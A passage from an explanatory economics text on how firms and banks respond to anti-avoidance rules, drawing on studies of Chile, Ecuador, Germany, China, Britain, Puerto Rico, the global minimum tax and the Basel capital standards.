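Suppose multinationals pay an average of $10 million in tax before a reform and $13 million afterwards, while domestic firms outside the reform go from $10 million to $12 million. The reform probably raised the multinationals' tax by only $1 million, since domestic firms' tax rose by $2 million without it. If the reform would have added $4 million to the tax of a multinational that did nothing in response, the multinationals avoided $3 million of that, so the share restored is 75%. If we looked only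 at the multinationals, we would attribute their whole $3 million increase to the reform and put the share at 25%.

Researchers can use the domestic firms to estimate what would have happened without the reform, whereas with only a chronology they would have to guess. They still have to estimate the $4 million from other evidence, such as how much profit the multinationals were shifting. They must also assume that the two groups would have continued to move in parallel without the reform. They can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to.

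### Chile: more paperwork, same payments

From 2012, Chile required multinationals to report every transaction with a foreign affiliate and to justify the price. Before that, the tax authority had to show that a price was wrong. The authority also doubled its number of specialists, and its audits of internal prices rose from 7 in 2010 to an average of 54 a year between 2012 and 2015.

Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues (2022), in *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning*, first checked whether multinationals were shifting profits, which the reform was meant to stop. They compared each multinational's payments to its affiliates in a country with its payments to unrelated firms there. Where the tax rate was one percentage point lower, payments to affiliates were about 5% higher, while payments to unrelated firms hardly differed.

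If the reform had worked, this sensitivity to tax rates would have fallen. Instead, the estimate rose slightly, from 4.9% to 6.2% per percentage point, though given the margin of error the true figure could be as low as 4.2%. Imports from affiliates showed no drop in sensitivity either.

Bustos and colleagues then compared the tax paid by 2,755 multinationals with that paid by 11,333 domestic firms that trade or make payments abroad. Chile raised its corporate tax rate from 17% to 20% in 2011, just as the reform began, so comparing multinationals' taxes before and after the reform would have been badly misleading. The increase applied to both groups, so comparing them removes its effect. Because the multinationals were much larger, the researchers measured tax relative to payroll and adjusted for industry and size. Domestic sales, which the reform should not have affected, moved in parallel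 in the two groups throughout.

Estimates of the reform's effect on the multinationals' tax range from −0.18% to +0.58%, depending on how many years they include, and none is distinguishable from zero. An earlier study put Chile's loss from profit shifting at 20% of the corporate tax that multinationals paid. If the reform would have ended all of this shifting had firms not responded, even the highest estimate implies that they restored 97% of the savings they would have lost. If it would have ended only a quarter, the share is 88%. The 20% may be too high, since Koch and colleagues report in their review of European rules that correcting for double-counted profits cuts some global estimates by about half. If the 20% is halved and the reform would have ended only a quarter of the shifting, the share is 77%.

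These percentages assume that the reform threatened the companies' savings. If their old prices would have survived an audit, a company that did nothing would have kept its savings. But the average multinational did reduce the number of countries in which it paid affiliates, by 36%, and the whole drop was in countries that are not tax havens.

Bustos and colleagues also conducted 20 interviews with specialists at consulting firms, multinationals and the tax authority. The four largest accounting firms said their transfer pricing staff in Chile had grown from 8 to 95 in three years. Employment records show a rise from 9 to 67, and no similar growth among other tax consultants. Companies first hired the consultants to complete the new reports. Once the consultants knew a client's accounts, they sold that client ways to save tax, such as buying services from one well-chosen country instead of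 several. That would explain the 36% drop. In terms of the earlier cost model, the reform forced companies to pay much of the set-up cost of tax planning.

One consultant said that companies were so disorganized before the reform that they didn't notice they had "left money on the table". Consultants have an interest in saying this, but if it is true, many of these companies had not been trying very hard to lower their taxes until someone offered to do it for them.

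### Ecuador: a dollar of revenue, a dollar of costs

Firms in Ecuador responded to a tax check by misreporting, which is evasion rather than avoidance if it was deliberate. The case is still useful because the tax years in question had already ended, so the firms could change only what they reported.

In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that seemed to have declared too little revenue. It had compared their tax returns with records from customers, credit card companies, banks and customs, and it asked them to file again. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that only 10% to 20% of the firms filed again. Some emails never arrived, and the authority couldn't prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice unless it had delivered the notice by hand.

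When the notice stated the authority's own revenue figure, firms that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between that figure and what they had first declared. When the notice left the figure out, they raised their declared revenue by only 36 cents per dollar. In both cases they also raised their declared costs, by an average of 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. They most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to check.

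For a gap of $100, a firm that knew the authority's figure declared about $93 more revenue and $89 more costs, so its taxable profit rose by less than $4. The added costs offset about 96% of the added revenue. Most firms that ignored the notice lost nothing.

Some of the added costs may have been genuine. Auditors look for low profit relative to revenue, so a firm has a reason to appear small by under-reporting both revenue and costs. In the wider population of firms, 5% of returns with tax due declared lower costs than suppliers and customs had reported. But honest mistakes can't easily explain why 28% of the notified firms had declared no revenue at all, or why the costs rose almost one for one even when the gap was hundreds of thousands of dollars.

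Carrillo and colleagues had no formal comparison group and compared each firm's returns before and after the notice. That is probably good enough, since firms that received no notice almost never amended an old return. The study is weaker evidence of goals that belong to firms rather than to their owners. The median notified firm had declared annual revenue between $100,000 and $140,000, and in a business that small the owner's wish to pay less tax could explain the whole result, as with Puff Bar.

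### Germany: a tax haven in the suburbs

From 2016, corporate groups with revenue above €750 million had to report their profits, tax and staff in each country to tax authorities, and the European Union tightened its rules on interest deductions and foreign subsidiaries. Gaul and Schulz (2026), in *The Effect of Global Anti-Tax Avoidance Efforts on Sub-National Profit Shifting*, asked whether the affected groups moved profit to low-tax places inside Germany instead.

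German companies pay about 15.8% in federal tax, plus a local tax of 7% to 31.5% that each municipality sets. A group can copy the medical-device example within Germany by giving a subsidiary in a low-tax town the right to license its patents and collect the royalties.

Gaul and Schulz identified 27 municipalities close to large cities, including Grünwald, outside Munich, that kept their local business tax rates far below their neighbours'. After 2015, revenue from the tax in these places rose by about €740 more per inhabitant than elsewhere, from a base of €2,120. They do not attribute this to the new rules, because word of the tax advantage may simply have spread.

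Their main test compares groups above and below €750 million, before and after 2015, and checks whether the gap between them changed more for groups that already had subsidiaries in foreign tax havens. Large groups with such subsidiaries had the most to lose, so they should have responded the most. Gaul and Schulz report that these groups' average number of subsidiaries in the 27 municipalities rose from 3.8 to 4.6. The rules did not make groups more likely to enter one of these municipalities for the first time.

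The evidence is weaker than it looks. By the same calculation, large groups without foreign havens went from 0.91 subsidiaries to 1.1, which is the same increase of about 21%. Adding up the coefficients in their simplest regression also gives quite different averages:

| Average number of subsidiaries in the 27 municipalities | Up to 2015 | After 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Large groups with a foreign haven | 0.29 | 0.32 |
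| Large groups without one | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Smaller groups with a foreign haven | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Smaller groups without one | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The estimated effect is 0.69 subsidiaries, but the groups expected to move added only 0.03. Nearly all the rest comes from a drop in the comparison group, large groups without foreign havens. Difference-in-differences assumes that the affected groups would otherwise have had the same drop, which is hard to believe here without knowing why the comparison groups left.

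A count of subsidiaries also doesn't measure how much profit they earned, so nobody can calculate the share of lost tax savings that firms restored. That share can't have been large, though. At the average local rate of 12.6%, a German company pays 28.4% of its profit in tax. Each euro of profit moved to a country with no tax saves it 28.4 cents, and each euro moved to the German municipality with the lowest rate saves 5.6 cents. A group that could no longer shift profit abroad and moved all of it to that municipality instead would restore only about a fifth of its savings.

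Large groups could also change which affiliates they shifted profit from. Doeleman found that country-by-country reporting reduced the total profit that groups shifted to havens, but could increase the amount shifted from affiliates in high-tax countries. The tax authority in a high-tax country might therefore see no drop in the profit leaving it.

### The global minimum tax

The first example applied the 15% floor to all of the subsidiary's profit. In practice, a group that pays less than 15% in a country subtracts an allowance for its staff and physical assets there, known as the substance carve-out, and owes the top-up only on the remaining profit.

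Suppose a group has €80 million of profit in a haven, where it pays 5%, or €4 million. That rate is 10 points below the minimum, so if the group's carve-out is €10 million, it owes a top-up tax of 10% on the other €70 million, which is €7 million.

The haven can collect the €7 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates. A haven that refuses to take part may therefore hand the revenue to another country. But this system works only if enough countries join. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) found that only a limited group had adopted all the main mechanisms by 2026. China, India and the United States had taken no substantive steps towards adopting them.

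The OECD (2026) compared the 2024 accounts of groups just above and just below the €750 million revenue threshold. Effective tax rates rose in the covered groups relative to the others, with no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. The OECD estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts (Thomas, Reuters, July 2026). This estimate is extrapolated from the measured rise in tax rates, so it depends on the largest multinationals having responded roughly as the groups near the threshold did.

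Before the tax began, the OECD projected that it would eventually raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. The first-year estimate is equivalent to $90 billion to $124 billion, about 38% less when comparing midpoints. Part of that gap arose without any action by companies, because many countries hadn't yet adopted the tax and temporary exemptions applied, so the 38% shouldn't be read as the share restored.

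Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that one year is too short to rule out harm to investment. He combines the OECD's estimate that effective tax rates rose by 1.7 percentage points with other researchers' findings on how taxes affect investment, and calculates that investment will eventually fall by about 8%. He is right that companies plan factories years ahead, so a single year of accounts is weak evidence on investment. The 8% figure is less convincing because, as he acknowledges, the carve-out exempts part of the return on physical assets, although this exemption will shrink over time.

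The exemption for American groups, agreed on 5 January 2026, covers the parent-country and backstop versions of the top-up. Groups from other countries can also get it if their home country has a comparable minimum tax, but so far only the United States qualifies. Michel thinks the exemption hardly weakens the tax, since American groups already pay a minimum tax at home on their foreign profits. The OECD's results partly support this view, because the estimated rise in effective rates was larger when American groups were left out.

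Under the exemption, a country can still top up the tax on profits that American groups book there. Ireland's deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects the 15% rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Much of the profit that moved to Ireland when the Double Irish closed is now taxed somewhat more heavily.

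### Signs of adaptation

Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026), an opinion piece by a trade union's head of tax, describes companies aiming for an effective rate just above 15%. It says some are moving staff and assets to low-tax countries to enlarge their carve-out, which would change their actual operations and not just relabel them. The article gives no figures or company names, so it is better evidence of what tax managers are considering than of how much they have recovered.

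Governments are also offering substitutes, such as refundable tax credits. The rules treat certain credits of this kind as income instead of as a cut in tax. Suppose a country taxes €100 million of profit at 15% and pays the company a €5 million credit. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the effective rate would be 10% and the top-up would cancel the benefit. Because it counts as income, the rate is 15/105, or 14.3%, and the top-up is only €0.75 million, so the company keeps €4.25 million of the credit. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel examined 223 tax systems and found low-tax countries turning to incentives of this kind. A company has adapted only if it does something to qualify for the credit, such as moving its research.

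### Why the minimum tax has raised money so far

Ecuador's notices covered the revenue firms reported but not the costs they deducted. Chile required better evidence for the prices firms charged their own affiliates, but moving a dollar of profit abroad still saved as much tax as before. The European rules made it harder to shift profit abroad but left the tax differences between German municipalities in place, so firms still had an incentive to shift profit between municipalities, even if the evidence that they did so is weak. The minimum tax reduces the difference in tax rates itself, which makes every way of shifting profit less worthwhile, as in the earlier cost model.

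Chile's multinationals paid no more tax even in the first years after the reform. The groups covered by the minimum tax paid more in 2024, although they had known about it since the international agreement of October 2021 and had more than two years to prepare. So the difference probably isn't just that the minimum tax is new and companies need longer to get around it.

The minimum tax also leaves some gaps open. A company pays about 22.8% even in the German municipality with the lowest rate, well above the floor, so the tax does not discourage a group from moving profit to Grünwald. A group with less than €750 million in revenue can still use a foreign haven as it did before. If companies are recovering their savings under the new rules, the effective rates of groups just above the threshold should drift back towards those of groups just below it over the next few years, even where governments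 haven't changed the law.

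## Reported figures against real activity

A group's effective tax rate could return to its old level because the group moved staff and machines to a low-tax country or because it reworded some contracts, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. Joel Slemrod, an American economist, ranks responses to tax by how readily people make them. Changes in timing come first. If the tax rate will drop in January, a company can send its December invoices a few weeks late. Changes in accounting, financing and labels come next, as when a group lends money to a subsidiary instead of buying its shares. Real responses, such as closing a factory, come last.

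An American tax law passed in 1986 prompted many responses of the easier kinds. It raised the tax on capital gains from the following year, and investors hurried to sell before then. It also cut the top rate of personal income tax below the corporate rate, and many businesses changed to legal forms whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns. In an article for the NBER (2002), an American organisation of economic researchers, Slemrod attributes most of the rise in high earners' reported income after 1986 to this sort of timing and shifting, and little of it to people working more.

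### What each kind of response says about a goal

Relabelling is good evidence of what a firm is aiming at. If a company reports an activity differently but keeps the same staff, products and customers, little besides the tax bill or some other reported figure can explain the change. But relabelling usually costs little, so it is weak evidence of how much the firm values that aim. A company that moves a factory may be giving up a great deal for lower tax, or it may have wanted cheaper labour anyway.

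Slemrod's ranking also implies that a firm seeking the highest after-tax profit should use up the cheap responses before turning to expensive ones. If a company moves a factory to save tax it could have saved by changing an invoice, it is either careless or pursuing another goal.

For some purposes, the kind of response does not matter. The survey *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* gives the example of calculating what it costs society to raise another dollar of tax, which depends, with some qualifications, only on the total response. That may be why many studies measure only the total.

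It is also hard to separate changes in reported figures from changes in real activity. Slemrod argues in *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* that researchers can't in general do this unless they can observe something that affects the cost of avoidance. Sometimes an outsider can check the activity directly. Anyone can weigh a vehicle that a manufacturer made heavier to get into a laxer class, and a supervisor who suspects a bank of understating its risk can look at the loans. Spending that a firm reports as research on its tax return is harder to check.

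### China: research and office costs

China taxed companies that qualified as high-tech at 15%, when the ordinary rate from 2008 was 25%. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 6% of its sales on research if it was small, 4% if it was medium-sized, and 3% if its sales were above 200 million yuan, or about $30 million.

Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan and profit of 30 million. The lower rate saves it 3 million a year. If it already spends 2.9% of its sales on research, it needs to spend only another 0.3 million to qualify. If it spends 1%, it must spend another 6 million, which is twice the saving.

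Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, looked for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just on the favourable side of a legal threshold. In 2011 tax returns, small companies bunched at 6%, medium-sized ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and none bunched at the thresholds for other sizes. Before 2008, when the minimum was 5% for everyone, companies bunched at 5%.

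The large foreign-owned companies are the most interesting case because the reform was close to a pure perturbation test for them. Until 2008 they paid reduced rates just for being foreign-owned, and they showed no clear bunching. After the reform abolished those rates, the same companies bunched at 3%, which gave them another way to a low rate.

Bunching shows that firms aim at the threshold, but not how they reach it. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, travel and equipment, so the easiest trick is to call some of those costs research. If firms did this, their other administrative costs should drop suddenly at the threshold, and they did:

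| Size of company | Research threshold, % of sales | Drop in other administrative costs, % of sales | Drop as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.4 | 23% |
| Medium | 4 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Large | 3 | 0.8 | 26% |

Sales figures showed no such jump, although a company could also have qualified by under-reporting its sales. The authorities have a second record of sales in customers' tax invoices.

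The companies that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't, so the drop does not directly measure relabelling. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of research and the risk of punishment, and fitted it to the returns of large firms. They estimate that, on average, relabelled costs made up 24.2% of the research spending that qualifying firms reported. The share ranged from about 4% for a firm near the bottom of the distribution to 42% for one near the top. Real research also rose, by 16.4% for the median firm.

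These figures make the response look more genuine than it was. If the company with sales of 300 million yuan reports 9 million of research, and 24.2% of that is relabelled, its real research is 6.8 million. If the tax break raised real research by 16.4%, the company would have spent about 5.9 million without it. The tax break would therefore have raised reported research by 3.1 million, of which about 2.2 million, or roughly two-thirds, was relabelling. Combining an average with a median like this is crude, but relabelling clearly makes up a much larger share of the increase than of the total.

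There is an innocent explanation for some of the drop in administrative costs. A company that wants the tax break has a reason to count its research properly for the first time, or to cut office spending to pay for more research. Chen and colleagues tried assuming that a quarter of the drop was a real change of this kind, and their other estimates hardly moved. They did not test a much larger fraction. They also found that the programme raised productivity, which relabelling can't do, so at least some of the extra research seems to have been useful. (Deliberately reporting office costs as research to get the lower rate breaks the rules, so it is closer to what the Ecuadorian firms did than to lawful avoidance.)

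Real research also makes relabelling easier to get away with. A company with a laboratory can pass off some travel costs as research more plausibly than one without. Slemrod calls this the avoidance-facilitating effect. A real response may therefore be partly a means of relabelling, so a firm that hires ten scientists to qualify for a lower rate is not necessarily pursuing science.

### Britain: the cap on interest

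In 2010 Britain limited the interest that large multinational groups could deduct. The rule, called the worldwide debt cap, compared a group's net debt in Britain with what the whole group owed to outsiders. If the British figure was more than 75% of the worldwide one, the group lost the deduction for interest on the excess. The British figure could easily be larger, because a loan from a sister company counts as debt in Britain but cancels out in the group's worldwide accounts.

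The median group that failed this test had £12.1 million of net debt in Britain and owed outsiders £5.5 million worldwide. It could still deduct the interest on £4.1 million of its British debt (75% of the £5.5 million), but not on the other £7.9 million.

Bilicka, Qi and Xing (2021), in *Real Responses to Anti-Tax Avoidance*, matched 188 groups that failed the test with 188 groups of similar size, industry and home country that passed. Relative to the groups that passed, those that failed cut their British debt by 64% and borrowed 39% more from outsiders worldwide. The extra borrowing raised the amount they could deduct in Britain. By 2014, 62% of the groups that had failed were under the limit. Their foreign subsidiaries took on more debt, especially in countries with higher tax rates, where a deduction for interest is worth more. In 2017, Britain began basing the limit on a measure of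 earnings instead of worldwide debt, perhaps because the old formula encouraged groups to borrow.

So far this is the middle of Slemrod's ranking. But the groups also moved real operations, and foreign groups moved far more than British ones:

| Change compared with similar groups that passed the test | British groups | Foreign groups |
|---|---|---|
| Net debt in Britain | −59% | −78% |
| Worldwide debt to outsiders | +25% | +97% |
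| Jobs in Britain | No significant change | −11.3% |
| Tax paid in Britain | +21.3% | No significant change |

Across all the affected groups, British jobs fell by 3.9% and British fixed assets by 11.4%. Jobs and assets abroad rose, and the groups as a whole did not shrink significantly, so they seem to have moved work abroad instead of cutting it. Bilicka and colleagues calculate that by 2014 the foreign groups had cut about 4,000 jobs in Britain and added about 8,600 elsewhere. The tax they paid abroad didn't change significantly, because the extra debt there offset the extra activity.

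A rule limiting interest deductions could affect where people work in two ways. A group that can't deduct its interest pays more to finance a British factory, so fewer factories are worth building. Many countries also limit a subsidiary's debt in proportion to its equity or assets, so a group that wants to put more debt into one of these countries may have to put more assets there too, which is another example of the avoidance-facilitating effect.

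Foreign groups seem to have recovered most of what the cap would have cost them in British tax, but only about 50 of them failed the test, too few to estimate the recovered share reliably. The behavior of the British groups is harder to explain if firms care only about tax, because they reduced their debt but kept their operations at home and paid more tax. Those that already held more of their assets in Britain moved less. Moving may have cost them more, or their managers may have preferred to stay, and the accounts can't show which.

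In the accounts, a change on paper can also look like a change in real activity. Total assets shrink when a subsidiary repays a loan with cash, even if its operations don't change. Fixed assets are a better measure, but in British accounts they can include patents and shares in other companies, which a group can transfer without moving any machinery. Jobs are harder to relabel, but if a group sells a British subsidiary, the staff drop out of the group's figures even if they keep doing the same work.

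Another weakness is that the comparison has only two years before the cap, 2008 and 2009, both during the financial crisis. Britain was also cutting its corporate tax rate and had just stopped taxing most dividends from foreign subsidiaries. Bilicka and colleagues checked whether these events affected the two sets of groups differently and found no sign that they did.

### Puerto Rico: a haven with no close substitute

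American companies used to pay essentially no US tax on profits they booked in Puerto Rico. A drug company could use a patent to shift profit there, like the group in the medical-device example, and bring it home at once untaxed, which it couldn't do with profit from Bermuda. Congress repealed the tax break in 1996 and phased it out over ten years. In 1995 it was worth $5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the companies' Puerto Rican affiliates paid in local wages, according to NBER's *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit*.

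Suárez Serrato (2018) estimates in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* that the companies offset only about 20% of the lost credits by claiming other credits more aggressively. Their effective tax rates rose by 4.65 to 6 percentage points compared with other firms, and they did not expand into other havens.

That last result may fit the earlier cost model, even though it looks like a failure to find the nearest unblocked strategy. In that model, a firm whose routes have separate costs doesn't replace one it loses, and a company that used both Puerto Rico and Bermuda could have had separate costs for each.

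The companies changed their real operations, cutting worldwide investment by 10% compared with other firms. The foreign share of their investment rose from 43% to roughly 48%. By 2006 they employed 6.7% fewer people on the mainland.

Profit shifting can support investment at home because it lowers the tax on the investment's earnings. Suppose a plant in Ohio costs $100 million and earns $10 million a year, and the tax rate is 35%. If the company books all of the profit at home, it keeps $6.5 million. If it can book half of it tax-free in Puerto Rico, it keeps $8.25 million. If shareholders require at least $7.5 million a year, the company builds the plant only if it can shift the profit.

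Cancelling the plant doesn't recover any of the lost tax saving, but it does spare the company an investment that is no longer profitable. That fits a firm that pursues profit after tax better than one that pursues a low tax bill for its own sake. Because cancelling a plant restores none of the tax saving, the share restored can be as low as 20% even for a firm that responds strongly. The foreign groups in Britain are the opposite case, since their tax hardly changed but many of their jobs moved.

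Suárez Serrato estimated the effect by comparing companies that had a site in Puerto Rico with similar ones that didn't. The two groups had moved in parallel before 1996. Because the companies with sites were mostly large manufacturers, which had other troubles in those years, he also compared American counties by how many of their workplaces belonged to the affected companies. Job growth was 7.2 percentage points lower in a county with high exposure than in one with low exposure, and controlling for Chinese competition and trade with Mexico made little difference.

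If rivals hired the workers whom the affected companies let go, the gap between the two sets of firms would exaggerate the jobs lost, because the same job would count once as a loss and once as a gain. But for every job the affected companies cut, the average county lost about 3.6 others, so local rivals don't seem to have replaced those jobs, though rivals in other counties might have.

The OECD's 2026 study of the global minimum tax found no significant fall in investment or jobs. In the Puerto Rican estimates, each extra percentage point on the effective tax rate went with a drop in investment of about 1.8%, or up to 3.1% for the companies most exposed. The minimum tax raised effective rates by about 1.7 points, so those estimates would imply a drop of 3% to 5%, less than the 8% that Michel calculated.

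A drop of 3% would be easy to miss in a single year of accounts. But the companies in Puerto Rico cut investment soon after the repeal, well before they lost all their credits, so later accounts may not show a much larger effect. Employment fell slowly over the ten years, so one year is too short to rule out job losses. Because of the carve-out, the minimum tax may also affect investment less than the repeal did.

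## Supervisory and loan records: how banks respond to capital rules

Company accounts rarely show whether a firm changed what it does or only how it reports it. Bank supervisors have better records, which show what each large borrower owes, how likely the bank thinks that borrower is to default, and how much equity each subsidiary of a banking group holds. Researchers have used such records to study how banks responded to three versions of the Basel rules, the capital standards that an international committee of bank supervisors agrees on and national regulators put into force.

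### Basel I: vehicles with a guarantee

Basel I, agreed in 1988, sorted assets into a few classes with fixed weights. Banks had to hold capital equal to 8% of a loan to any company, however risky the company was. They could avoid most of this requirement by moving loans into a separate vehicle. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied the largest group of such vehicles, known as conduits.

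A conduit bought mortgages, other loans and securities that matured in three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within a month, and repaid each batch by selling another. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which considered the paper safe because the bank behind the conduit guaranteed it.

The capital charge depended on the wording of the guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. American regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of buyers and at first required no capital for it. Banks then defined default so that the paper almost always fell due before the assets could count as in default. For $100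 million of corporate loans, a bank needed $8 million of capital under a credit guarantee and none under a liquidity guarantee, though it bore almost the same risk.

Banks' use of conduits came under threat after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debt in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. The body that sets American accounting standards began a review, and the growth of conduits stalled. In December 2003 the body told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets unless someone else bore the expected loss. Banks responded by selling outsiders "expected loss notes", whose holders bore the losses predicted by past default rates. Those losses were so small that, by one estimate, the notes came to only about 0.1% of the assets. On a conduit of $10 billion, outsiders would cover about $10 million of losses and the bank nearly all the rest. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93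 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

In July 2004 the banking regulators made the exemption permanent but set the capital charge for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal charge, or $0.8 million in the example. Commercial banks' paper with these guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

Credit was booming in those years, so the timing is weak evidence. Acharya and colleagues have stronger evidence from comparisons between banks. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets made more use of liquidity guarantees but not of credit guarantees, which carried much the same risk without saving capital.

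A bank's regulatory capital ratio, however, did not reliably predict its use of conduits. Acharya and colleagues point out that conduits kept this ratio up, so the banks that relied on them most would no longer look short of capital. That is reasonable, but it means that almost no result for the regulatory ratio could have counted against their explanation.

The financial crisis showed that banks had been bearing most of the conduits' risk. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors then refused to buy new paper from many conduits, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Acharya and colleagues searched announcements by the rating agency Moody's for conduits that had failed to repay. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and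 every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. If the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion.

The banks were relabelling assets on a very large scale, since the assets had a new legal owner but the banks still took the losses. Pursuing a low capital requirement also eventually hurt the banks' shareholders. In the three days around the BNP Paribas announcement, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a bank with no conduits.

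### Trust-preferred securities

Banks could also change what they counted as capital. In October 1996 the Federal Reserve let bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks, count trust-preferred securities towards their required capital, up to a limit. A holding company sets up a trust, which sells the securities to investors and lends the proceeds to the company. The company can postpone interest payments for up to five years without defaulting, which makes the loan a little like shares. But it can also deduct the interest from its taxable profit, as with any other debt.

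A holding company with $80 million of capital could sell $20 million of these securities and use the money to buy back its own shares. Its regulatory capital would still be $80 million, but only $60 million of that would be shareholders' money. Between 1996 and 2007, American holding companies as a group both sold these securities and bought back shares.

Almost any American bank holding company could issue trust-preferred securities, whereas only the very largest could afford a conduit. Yet Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2015) examined 857 holding companies in *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?*, and hundreds never issued the securities. They expected the securities to appeal only to banks that wanted to be riskier than the rules allowed. A bank with loyal depositors and profitable customers has a lot to lose from failure, so it holds more capital than the rules require.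 If it wants to borrow more, it can do so in the ordinary way.

The data fit this prediction. Banks with less valuable businesses used the securities more, and so did banks with less capital to spare above the minimum. The pattern held without banks that had over $50 billion of assets, so an expectation of government rescue probably doesn't explain it. Managers' incentives probably don't explain it either. Saving tax doesn't seem to be the main reason, because a bank could have had the same deduction by issuing deeply subordinated debt, which ranks behind its other debts, but over 85% of the companies never issued such debt except in connection with trust-preferred securities.

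A bank may have had little spare capital because it liked risk, and such a bank may take up any new kind of financing. This explanation is close to what Boyson and colleagues claim. During the crisis, the banks that relied more on these securities earned less and were more likely to need government money.

As in the earlier cost model, the banks that did not use this route probably had nothing to gain from it, so their inaction doesn't show that they lack a goal.

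### Basel II: the bank estimates its own risk

Basel I's fixed weights encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in each class. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks set the weights with their own models once supervisors had approved the models. The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The weight rises with this probability, most steeply for the safest borrowers.

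Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's credit register, which lists every loan of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 chose the new method. Supervisors approved it one portfolio at a time over several years, so during that period a bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans and had no effect on the requirement for others.

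This made a good test possible, because some firms borrowed both from a bank whose model already determined the loan's capital requirement and from a bank whose model was still awaiting approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default that year. On average, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it affected capital. For a typical firm, this means a default probability of about 0.3% instead of 0.38%, which cuts the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

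The averages for all the loans of the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 show the same gap:

| | Estimate doesn't affect capital | Estimate sets capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default probability | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight by the model formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Loan losses | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Germany had a recession in these years, but banks being surprised by it seems unlikely to explain the gap. The same banks' estimates were about right, or a little too high, for loans whose capital requirements didn't depend on them, and the gap continued after the economy recovered.

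The interest rates suggest that the lenders knew the risk. The banks charged more on the loans they reported to supervisors as safer, and even for the same firm in the same year, the rate was similar or higher where the reported risk was lower. The credit register doesn't include interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayments and the borrowers' accounts, which they could do only for a smaller sample.

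The errors in the banks' estimates depended on how much the bank gained from them, which should not be true of honest mistakes. The estimates were furthest below the actual default rate for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimated probability saves the most capital. Banks with less capital to spare and banks whose business consisted mostly of loans also reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same firm.

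The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which hardly changed when a loan moved to the new method. The problem was mostly in new loans. In 2010 the shortfall in the estimates was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it, and say they are not alleging fraud. For example, a loan officer might learn which firms the model rates well and lend to the ones that look better in their accounts than they are. The bank would then hold less capital without anyone entering a false number.

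Behn and colleagues calculate that the capital requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher if the banks had used actual default rates. That implies a requirement of about €46 billion, when the regulators' formula should have produced about €80 billion. The banks that used models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

### Basel III: moving capital within the group

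Basel III addressed both routes. It limited banks' discretion in their models, and from 2015 it required American banks to hold common equity of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, a requirement that trust-preferred securities could not satisfy. An extra buffer raised this to 7% by 2019. The requirement applies to each bank and to the holding company's group as a whole, but not separately to the group's other subsidiaries, such as stockbrokers, consumer lenders and asset managers.

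Among those subsidiaries, the median one funds 69% of its assets with equity, compared with about 10% for the median bank, according to *Capitalizing on Nonbanks* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The median subsidiary accounts for under 2.5% of its group's assets but nearly 16% of the group's equity.

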